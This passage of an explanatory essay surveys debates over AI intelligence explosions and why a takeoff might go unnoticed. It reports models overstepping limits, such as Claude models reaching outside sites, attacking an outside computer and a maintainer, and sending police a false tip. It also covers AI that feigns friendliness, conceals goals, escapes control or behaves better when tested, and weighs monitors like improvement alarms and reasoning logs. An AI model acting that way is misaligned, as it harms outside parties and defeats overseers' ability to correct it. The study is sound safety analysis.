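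Bostrom's best-known example uses the most favourable of these assumptions. He supposed that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months while people work on it at a constant rate, which was roughly the combined pace of better software and Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. For constant effort to produce repeated doublings, recalcitrance must halve each time. He then added the system's own effort to that of its makers. From the point when the two contribute equally, intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the 18th month, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses these figures to show how strong the assumption is.

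Yudkowsky's paper has a cruder calculation of the same kind. If chip designers run on their own chips, the first doubling of their speed takes 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, so their speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not treat the figure as a serious forecast, but he thought faster designers would produce faster progress. The formula clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it, because how recalcitrance behaves is still unknown.

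### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so if intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, progress should have slowed. But by his rough figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. Brain size seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period.

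He also argued from the energy that brains use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 per cent, and more thinking brought little extra benefit, evolution should have kept the saving and shrunk the brain. Instead, the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better ways of thinking must therefore have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. In the same way, cheaper lighting can lead people to install so many lamps that they spend more on light than before.

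In Bostrom's terms, a steady rise from constant effort suggests constant recalcitrance. If an AI then supplied its own effort, its growth would be exponential. Yudkowsky called this step, which is central to his argument, "folding in" the curve.

Human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times larger than an ape's, so large gains in ability don't always need enormous increases in hardware. This counts against one version of the fizzle, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast an AI would actually improve, partly because selection for intelligence may not have been constant. It probably became stronger once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting each other, so progress might have stayed steady even as further gains became harder.

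Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably become stronger but argued that the difficulty could not have risen much. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 770 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had become tiny, evolution would have nearly stopped.

Human achievements also depend on what people learn from each other, so they don't directly measure human brains. People reached the Moon because millions of them had shared knowledge over centuries through speech and writing. Learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain that an AI starting with human knowledge can't repeat. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only slightly past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since they still can't copy a skill from one brain to another. He acknowledged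 that such claims are hard to confirm or refute from growth records.

Even if he was right about the shape of the curve, it comes from a single lineage over millions of years, and it doesn't show how long one round of improvement would take in software.

### Hanson's objections and the replies

Hanson also expected very fast growth. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from these, he estimated that after another jump the world economy might double every week to month, compared with about every 15 years at the time of the debate. He thought the next jump would probably come from software copies of human brains, which firms could produce in huge numbers. The dispute was mostly about whether one small project could get ahead of everybody else.

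Hanson objected that useful systems improve through many small gains. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed a similar plan for computers in 1962. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In the book of the debate, Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

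Hanson made the same argument about larger systems. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that the more people use something, the more it tends to improve, and that the world economy should improve most smoothly because it has the most parts. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised, he suggested that the brain is probably similarly complex, which would leave little scope for a single brilliant change to its design. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general.

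Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped too little with inventing new tools. The important quantity, according to a comment under his post *Recursion, Magic*, is "the degree of reinvestable improvement". A mouse makes office work easier, but computer science might have been nearly as advanced without it. An AI that improved its own reasoning would use the improved reasoning in every later step. This difference explains why Engelbart's project fell short, but it does not show that an AI could find thousands of small improvements alone, particularly if people discover many of them only by using a product.

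Hanson also expected the gains to spread. Firms copy each other, share standards and buy parts from one another, so the winners' suppliers gain too. He thought the winners had pulled less far ahead in the shifts to farming and industry than in the earlier jumps, mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge spreads between countries. He wrote that China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at 3 per cent because China could import ideas that others had already developed. But chimpanzees could not import the genes behind human intelligence, so they fell further behind. He thought AIs might be in the chimpanzees' position, since the projects of the time used such different designs that an improvement to one would rarely work in another. If a discovery brought large enough returns, sharing would not matter much anyway. In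 his deliberately extreme example, a discovery gives its owner superintelligence within five seconds, and no rival is likely to make the same discovery in that time.

He conceded that Hanson's picture was more plausible because chess programs had improved faster after programmers began to publish their code. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a later extension of Bostrom's model, a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their discoveries, but the leader could gain a substantial advantage if projects keep them secret.

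One project would also have to compete with the rest of the world's research. Yudkowsky thought this was less difficult than it sounds, because most people are not scientists, most scientists do not work on AI, and those who do spend much of their time learning things that others already know. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilisation effectively devotes to the problem. He based this on an informal tally of inefficiencies, not on measurements.

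Their last disagreement was about method. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured trends, because it is easy to invent plausible mechanisms for a distant future. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. Moore's law, for example, describes chips designed by people. A mind running a million times faster than theirs would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if its next chip still took 18 months. Yudkowsky also complained that people who rely on past trends choose different ones. Hanson chose farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and an online commenter chose failed prophecies of a new world.

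Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's reliance on software brains left out the most important gains. He expected larger and faster minds to matter more than additional minds, and better-designed minds to matter most. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he thought it negligible. Yudkowsky admitted that his account gave only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson's method gave figures, but they depend on the assumption that the next jump will resemble the last few.

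### Thorstad's critique

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that accelerating growth would then continue until machines were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. Yudkowsky had argued that people who expect slow growth must also support their view, since they too are making a claim about how the difficulty of further improvement rises.

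Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the problem itself gets harder, no matter who works on it.

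Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink almost to nothing but the last tenth can't shrink, the program can never run more than ten times faster. Hardware is another obstacle, since chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors can't be smaller than atoms. These points are strongest against growth that depends on new hardware. Yudkowsky meant his second premise to avoid these objections, but software can have bottlenecks too.

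Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, and similar patterns appear in Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But the size of these gains is hard to judge. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Better software can also improve play without faster hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the program Deep Rybka 3 outscored IBM's Deep Blue by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing speed. However, people wrote that software, so it does not show that a chess program could improve itself.

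Thorstad also examines the argument of another supporter, the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern would last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

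His objections to Bostrom are that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant and that 33 million times as many transistors did not make computers 33 million times as intelligent. The first objection is weaker because Bostrom measures recalcitrance per unit of improvement, not per doubling. If chips double their transistor count every two years for 43 years, the count rises about three-million-fold, so even with 18 times the effort, the effort per added transistor falls by a factor of more than 100,000. However, nobody has shown that intelligence rises in step with transistor count, and without that link the history of chips cannot support Bostrom's assumption about minds.

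Thorstad does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible, and he allows that research may still move a short way beyond present knowledge despite declining returns. Even a short way could matter a great deal. In the chain-reaction example, a process with a *k* of 0.9 fizzles, but only after the first improvement has grown tenfold.

### The premise each side needs

Yudkowsky's scenario of a single runaway AI requires large returns that last through many short rounds of self-improvement, and a leader that keeps most of its gains to itself. Hanson can accept enormous growth as long as the gains spread. His *How Different AGI Software* argues that the other side must show that a small team sharing little can make innovations that are much more general, and individually much larger, than those in the history of software. Hanson's own argument depends on AI resembling earlier software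 in these respects. Christiano's later case for a slower takeoff does not rely on Hanson's software brains.

Thorstad's doubts apply to fast growth across a whole industry as well as within one project. For growth to stay slow, the difficulty of finding further improvements must rise faster than AI's ability to find them, or some bottleneck must hold back the whole process. To prevent a takeoff, either limit would have to take effect before AI far surpassed human ability.

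## Why would nobody notice in time?

Even a fast takeoff would be less dangerous if people noticed it while they could still stop it. Early writers gave several reasons why people might not notice in time. The takeoff could be over before anyone looked, the AI could conceal it, or a small project could keep its work secret. One scenario often combined all of these, but they call for different remedies. Frequent checks would catch a slow rise in ability that the AI did not hide, but they would do little against an AI that behaved well whenever someone checked. Outsiders would learn nothing about a secret project even if its own staff monitored the AI perfectly.

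### Too quick to watch

Yudkowsky dealt with speed and concealment in the tables of "conservative" assumptions in *Creating Friendly AI*. Five of the rows affect whether anyone could notice a takeoff and respond:

| | Easier case | Case to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Where growth can start | From an AI of nearly human intelligence | From a self-modifying program with no general intelligence |
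| What people can see of the AI's thinking | Enough to be certain that it is friendly | So little that it could probably hide hostile thoughts |
| What the AI can do to its own goals | Too little to rewrite them or resist changes | Whatever it likes, because it understands them |
| What happens after a serious mistake | Someone switches off the first version | There is no second attempt |

He justified these safety margins by the stakes. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI that could affect billions of people deserves as much attention as the certainty of one that controls traffic for a few million. He also thought the harder case for speed was the most likely outcome.

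If a program without general intelligence could start improving itself rapidly, there might be no obvious warning, because it might look like any other software. People would probably see a takeoff coming if only a nearly human AI could start one. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko, and it disturbed him that apparently nobody had considered it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had at least worked out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

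He also saw no reason to expect safety work to be finished by the time a takeoff began. The starting point would depend on the AI's computing power and how well it could rewrite its own code, not on how carefully its makers had designed its goals. If AI took longer to develop, computers would be faster by then, so a takeoff could start from a less intelligent AI and go faster.

Yudkowsky proposed that any self-improving program, however primitive, should count its own improvements, such as each new rule of thumb. If it normally makes 1,000 a day, it should alert its programmers when the day's count reaches 10,000 and stop improving itself at 50,000. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. The program should check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky wanted any rapid improvement to happen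 with the team present, not "unsupervised at 3 a.m.", which is when HQU makes its leap in Gwern's story.

Suppose such a program starts at its normal rate at 8 p.m. and the rate then doubles every hour. The first alert goes out at about 3:20 a.m. and the program stops improving itself at about 5:40 a.m., so the programmers have a little over two hours to wake up and decide what to do. If the rate doubles every month instead, more than five months pass before the program makes 50,000 improvements in a day. The alarm would catch a sudden jump but could miss a gradual rise for a long time. Yudkowsky suggested a variant that counts only the improvements no programmer has approved, so that a team could take a two-week holiday without returning to an unrecognisable program.

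He called the alarm makeshift. It counts improvements, not how important they are, so a few very important ones could fail to trigger it. A program that had begun to rewrite its own code might also mistake the alarm for a bug and delete it.

### An AI that conceals its progress

A mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably realise that its programmers would want to correct it. Yudkowsky expected it to feign friendliness and hide the change until it reached superintelligence. It might instead offer a bargain, such as waiting in storage until it could become a citizen, but he focused on deceit as the worse case.

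Bostrom made concealment a separate stage of his takeover scenario in *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), summarises the scenario in four phases:

1. Researchers build a seed AI, which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of that work and brings about an intelligence explosion.
3. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
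4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't oppose it.

The AI's success at hiding its plans depends partly on how fast it improves. In this scenario, it prepares in secret after the explosion, when it is already much cleverer than the people it deceives. Its makers could have noticed the explosion itself, unless it happened too fast. If the AI improved more slowly, it would probably spend a long time with a reason to deceive people but little skill at it. It would make mistakes, and its makers could catch it if they recognised those mistakes as attempts at deceit rather than ordinary errors.

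Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" in case an AI covered its tracks. The project would record every input and its exact timing on storage that neither the AI nor the staff could alter. If the hardware always responded to the same inputs in the same way, the team could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI that decided to hide something would then have to fool future tools as well as existing ones, because the team could still go back and examine the moment it made that decision.

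Few projects could have verified an AI's whole history. A team would need as much computing as the AI had used since it began, and a three-year-old project might take another three years to check. People would also have to write the tools for reading the record without the AI's help. Yudkowsky proposed a less demanding substitute, a component that writes the AI's thoughts in readable form to a log the AI cannot change. This works only if the intention to hide appears in the log before the AI acts on it. Companies now have something similar, since current models write out much of their reasoning. Staff can read it afterwards, but it may leave out things that influenced the model.

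A record also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it soon enough. A team that discovers the deceit six months later can still correct a weak AI, but would be too late to stop one that took over within a week.

Today's models match the hard case in one row of the 2001 table, because researchers can't yet reliably read a model's thoughts from its internal numbers. They match the easy case in another row, where Yudkowsky placed neural networks that can't see into themselves, because he thought such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals. But it wouldn't need that skill to behave better whenever it suspected a test.

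### The brain in a box in a basement

In their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about "a brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky pictured a small team, much like the AI teams of the time, combining some deep new insights with published research and working in its basement for a while until it built an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing.

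An audience member pointed out that researchers have good reasons to release partial results, which would make progress more gradual. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. When the questioner asked whether the team would release nothing until it had the finished AI, Yudkowsky suggested that outsiders would not be able to see its work in progress.

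The audience laughed, but Yudkowsky had seriously recommended secrecy in 2001. If a project was in the middle of a takeoff and the news might cause a global panic, he wanted it to call a safety adviser whom the institute hoped to employ. The adviser should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. In that case, some people would notice in time but deliberately keep quiet. He also thought a hostile superhuman AI would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if it were confined to a locked basement with no internet connection and a single text terminal.

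Hanson compared the basement team to a James Bond villain or Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a few helpers, far from the rest of the world. He thought an isolated AI would lose to everyone else because a good mind, like a large city, owes more to what it has accumulated than to how it is laid out. A better-planned city in an empty desert would not attract many people from New York. He also doubted that secrets would last, since software companies move to Silicon Valley knowing that employees will take some secrets to other firms and bring others in. Yudkowsky answered that financial firms don't show competitors their key insights, and that he knew of no group of companies that traded research only among themselves.

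Hanson accepted that a laboratory could surprise everyone with a software copy of a human brain. Such a copy would be useless until it was nearly perfect, and then it would suddenly work. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. He considered this fairly unlikely. He thought the basement scenario in general had a small chance of happening, but enough of one that somebody should pay attention to it.

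A few years later, a reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* still thought an AI project would be easy to hide. The reader argued that nuclear weapons need large, conspicuous facilities, while an AI project would need only some computers and a group of researchers, whom a country could hide in a basement and move around to avoid detection. The reader concluded that governments would publicly support a ban while secretly funding their own projects.

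The scale of training has since made this picture less plausible. Companies train frontier models, the most capable of their time, in data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. These data centres need land, power lines and vast numbers of chips, and anyone with satellite images can watch them being built. A small team might still have the decisive idea in a basement, but with current methods it would need a data centre to turn the idea into a frontier model.

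Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, still defends the basement scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He reports that most of his colleagues consider it anything from extraordinarily unlikely to already disproved. He thinks they are wrong because they expect today's language models to develop into superintelligence, while he expects someone to discover a different and fairly simple learning algorithm that will. His evidence is the human brain, whose design fits into a rather small genome but was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

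Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI to human level. It might then take no more than 30 person-years of research to get from a seemingly irrelevant AI to superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could build one, so governments would gain little from knowing where the giant data centres are. The AI could take over before anyone put it to use, even inside a company, and it would not need recursive self-improvement to do so.

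The brain shows that a very efficient learner is possible, but not that people can easily find its algorithm or run it on a graphics card. Byrnes acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not uncovered it. People who expect a slower takeoff reply that computing power has been a main driver of progress and would probably remain important under a new approach. If Byrnes is right, watching data centres would create a false sense of security. But as long as companies build AI as they do now, it would be hard to hide in a basement.

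### Behind company doors

Outsiders can see a data centre but not the models running in it. Internal deployment is a company's own use of an AI model before, or without, releasing it to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. Staff might then fail to notice that a model with the wrong goals was influencing their research. They might also know how powerful their models had become while governments and the public did not.

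Tests that a company runs just before public release come too late for either problem. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compares these tests with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests suit products whose main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model could also cause harm while its maker is still training it or using it privately.

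Companies increasingly use their models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The paper proposes that companies disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and how the company governs their use. These disclosures would be especially useful for spotting a seed AI, because one that emerged at a large company would probably start out as a research tool that nobody outside could try.

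Governments have begun to require some reporting. A California law passed in September 2025 required the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (2026), reports that the Trump administration said in October 2026 that AI companies must notify the affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. But a company can report an incident only after noticing it, so these duties do not make anyone notice sooner.

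Assessors who work inside a company might notice in time. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The assessors publish their own findings, although both companies can redact some material and OpenAI can ask for a delay. They can examine unreleased models, which makes it harder for a company to keep a large advance secret. However, they are there at the company's invitation, and a handful of people can't follow everything its models do.

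### What people missed in 2026

Anthropic learned during 2026 that its models had done things outside the company without its staff noticing. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's computer during a security exercise. Someone had set up the test wrongly, so the model could reach the internet despite being told it could not. Anthropic disclosed the attack only in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

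The model had tried eight times to abandon the broken exercise before it looked for other ways to finish. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the model had considered in only 1 per cent of its blocks of written reasoning whether the target might belong to an unrelated party. Otherwise it seemed to believe that the computer was part of the exercise. Staff used the record to reconstruct all this afterwards, but it had not led them to stop the attack. METR has agreed to investigate this incident and three similar ones independently.

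In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. The model acted against a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that this had caused no harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Testers therefore can't easily tell whether a newer model is safer in general or only when it suspects it is being tested.

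Anthropic found further cases in a review of its logs that began in July. The review first covered security tests that were supposed to have no internet access, then expanded to tests on live websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). On 9 October, the company disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside sites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

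One of these actions went unnoticed for 72 days. On 18 July, while working through example tasks on web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks.

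The early explanations for a failure to notice do not fit this case well. The model left a lasting record, and from the transcript it seemed to be inventing example content without trying to deceive anyone. It was running in one of Anthropic's own tests, not on an unknown person's computer. The company took a long time to find the right log. It runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, ITmedia reports, so a single odd result is easy to miss. In the early scenarios, a few programmers usually watched one extraordinary program, so they would have had far less to read.

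None of these models was improving itself, so the incidents are not evidence of rapid growth. How much a 72-day delay matters depends on how fast an AI is improving. In that time, its ability would grow by about 15 per cent if it doubled every year, and more than a thousandfold if it doubled every week.

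## Which stories carried the idea, and what can a story show?

Some years before Yudkowsky drew up his tables, science fiction writers had described machines that surpassed their makers within hours, and people who argued about seed AI cited their novels. The stories differ on what improves, how fast it improves and who is watching.

### An ancient archive and a block of silicon

Vinge (1992) described a complete takeoff in the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel published a year before his essay on the singularity. A small group of programmers settles with their families on a dead world to study a library buried for about five billion years. They follow its recipes and build a computer network faster than any at home. After about a year, the network becomes a superhuman mind, almost without the settlers realising. It falsifies what they see on every camera and in every message from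 home while it prepares to spread. A few settlers grow suspicious and quietly load their children onto a ship. When the AI discovers that they have also taken something from the archive that may be able to destroy it, it hurries, and in about ten seconds undergoes "more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization".

This is a hard takeoff, but the AI is not a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, because it uses stored instructions to rebuild a mind that once held power rather than working out for itself how to become more intelligent. The setting also helps make the takeoff possible. Clute (2020) explains in an introduction to the novel that Vinge divided his galaxy into zones. Godlike minds can arise only in the outermost zone, and machines closer to the centre can hardly become conscious.

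Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, describes self-improvement more explicitly. A programmer named Lawrence builds an AI, Prime Intellect, from a warehouse of processors that communicate through an invented faster-than-light effect. He binds it to the rules from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The first rule forbids it to harm people or let them come to harm. When Lawrence shows it some test data on the effect, it takes less than a minute to work out a new physics that lets it move matter at will. It then tries to save a dying 106-year-old woman in a nearby hospital and finds that it needs more computing power. In about 20 minutes, it copies its processors into a metre-long block of silicon that is nearly ten times as powerful as the warehouse.

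Prime Intellect does all this in front of its maker, his employers and two military officials. Lawrence thinks he still has a good chance of stopping it by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement, but he can't bring himself to kill what he has made. One of the officials later orders a nuclear strike, but by then the AI has replaced all the radioactive material on Earth with something harmless. These people saw what was happening and hesitated for a few minutes too long, so better monitoring would not have helped them.

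The new block makes Prime Intellect bigger without improving its design, and the AI's biggest jump in power comes from physics that Williams made up. In a technical note on the novel, Williams wrote that he did not find its account of AI development very realistic but needed it for the plot. He expected that real AIs would go through something like a childhood, and that people would build them more by discovering which techniques work than by designing a mind. His expectations were closer to later AI than either Lawrence's hand-written programs or the seed AI that Yudkowsky was planning a few years later.

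### AIs that talk their way out

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the position of the AI. Stars change brightness one after another, a second apart, and spell out a picture one bit at a time. The next picture arrives ten years later. The people in this world have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and they use the decade between pictures to study them. They slowly work out the physics of the senders' universe and conclude that their own is a simulation on one of the senders' computers. The senders turn out to be not very intelligent. Humanity pretends to be stupid too, persuades them to grant internet access, and pays an unsuspecting person to mix some vials that arrive in the post, which produces nanotechnology. The senders suspect nothing during the escape, which takes three days in their time and half a billion years in humanity's.

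No takeoff happens in this story. Yudkowsky has the hardware melt whenever someone tries to build a powerful AI, so people remain human throughout. Their advantage over the aliens is mostly speed. They have half a billion years to think in the aliens' three days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster. At the millionfold speed-up that Yudkowsky used in his argument about chip designers, they would have about 8,000 years. That might still be enough, but we can't tell from this story, because its humans have so much more time. The story is mainly relevant to the last premise of a hard takeoff, that an AI far ahead of people could turn thought into physical power.

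Alicorn (2019) expanded the story into a novelette, and Rational Animations adapted it into a film, *That Alien Message* (2024).

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is *My Little Pony* fan fiction in which the takeover happens in public and takes decades. According to TV Tropes, an AI expert named Hanna builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to run an online game, with the single goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns to upload human minds into the game. It needs only their verbal consent, and it gets one man drunk before asking for his. It also deletes Hanna's research from the internet and persuades programmers who might build a rival to move into the game. After the last human on Earth dies, it starts turning the planet into computing hardware, then moves on to other galaxies.

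Its customers can see the game spreading, and most of them like it. The AI succeeds mainly because it understands human psychology and thinks quickly. Iceman also makes fun of Williams's novel. Hanna daydreams that her AI will discover some basic law of physics and become omnipotent, then scolds herself for magical thinking. TV Tropes adds that some readers miss the warning because life as a pony looks so pleasant. Gwern, who wrote about the story in *MLP*, later had HQU consider whether it might be Celest-A.I. before it settled on Clippy.

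### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017), a non-fiction book about AI, with a story in which people keep a self-improving AI secret. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a large company, builds an AI named Prometheus that is best at programming other AI systems. On launch day it produces one improved version of itself after another, and by nightfall the team is using the tenth. The team keeps it off the internet. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs, then makes films, inventions and news programmes, which the team sells through companies that conceal their origin. The team eventually gains control of the world.

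Tegmark's Prometheus is the closest of these AIs to Yudkowsky's definition, because its growth comes mainly from AI designing better AI. Readers of the other stories could get the idea of a fast, surprising takeoff without encountering the argument about returns on self-improvement. Tegmark's story also fits present-day companies better than the others, since it only requires staff to keep their best model to themselves.

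### A failure without a takeoff

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to these stories. He thought an AI catastrophe would probably not involve a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive lead. His post describes two ways people could lose control, without characters, dates or a named AI.

In one story, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Companies and governments use such systems because they work, and for a while everyone gets richer. Many people notice that something is wrong, but no one ever faces an obvious emergency, and human judgement gradually loses its influence over where society is going.

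In the other story, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well because useful systems get more responsibility, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes many of them fail at once, and people can't recover. The collapse could be sudden, but the dependence that makes it possible builds up over years. An alarm like Yudkowsky's, which counts a program's improvements, would have no jump to detect.

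### Fictional evidence

Christiano gave reasons for expecting this kind of failure, and readers can dispute them. Events in a plot, however, happen when the author wants them to. Yudkowsky called the mistake of treating such events as evidence "generalization from fictional evidence". According to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk. He explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

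He wrote that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treated the films as precedents, though they didn't believe the films were true. Someone would ask whether smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet.

One problem is that writers choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films about humanity dying out without warning. Such an ending may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

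In working notes that survive in an annotated edition of his novel, Vinge wrote in January 1991 that the AI should not find out in the prologue that the weapon against it had got away, because he wanted it to be less prepared later in the book. As a result, a mind that has just outdone ten thousand years of civilisation pays almost no attention to a fleeing cargo ship. This detail serves the plot and is not evidence that superhuman AIs overlook things. Williams changed the speed of events in a similar way. In his 1982 outline, people needed a couple of thousand years to get from the faster-than-light effect to control over matter, but in the novel he cut this to a few years.

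A novelist also has to pick one outcome when nobody knows what would happen, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar.

Yudkowsky's most technical objection is that stories single out one possibility without evidence for it. One bit of evidence halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick out one among 2^100. Yudkowsky treated "AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*" as a claim that needs about that much evidence. Someone with 98 bits would be down to four candidates and could sensibly ask whether this was the right one. Someone who has only seen the film asks the same question without having ruled anything out. People then discuss capsules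 and don't consider the countless other things an AI might do.

Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* seven months after this essay, and the same objection applies to it: the aliens are easy to fool because he made them so. He used the story to illustrate a separate claim, that a mind could learn far more from a little data than any scientist ever has. Whether that is true depends on how much information the data contains and how much computing it takes to extract it. A commenter on *That Alien Message* usefully distinguished good reasoners, who carry a model that they have tested against many stories, from bad ones, who carry "a little bag of stories" and pull out whichever looks most like the present.

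### The cost of detail

Details make a story more convincing, but each one is another thing that could be wrong. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

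Takeover stories usually have many steps. If a scenario has ten, and each is 80 per cent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 per cent. A reader could find every step plausible and still have good reason to bet against the whole:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | All 5 steps | All 10 steps | All 20 steps |
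|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

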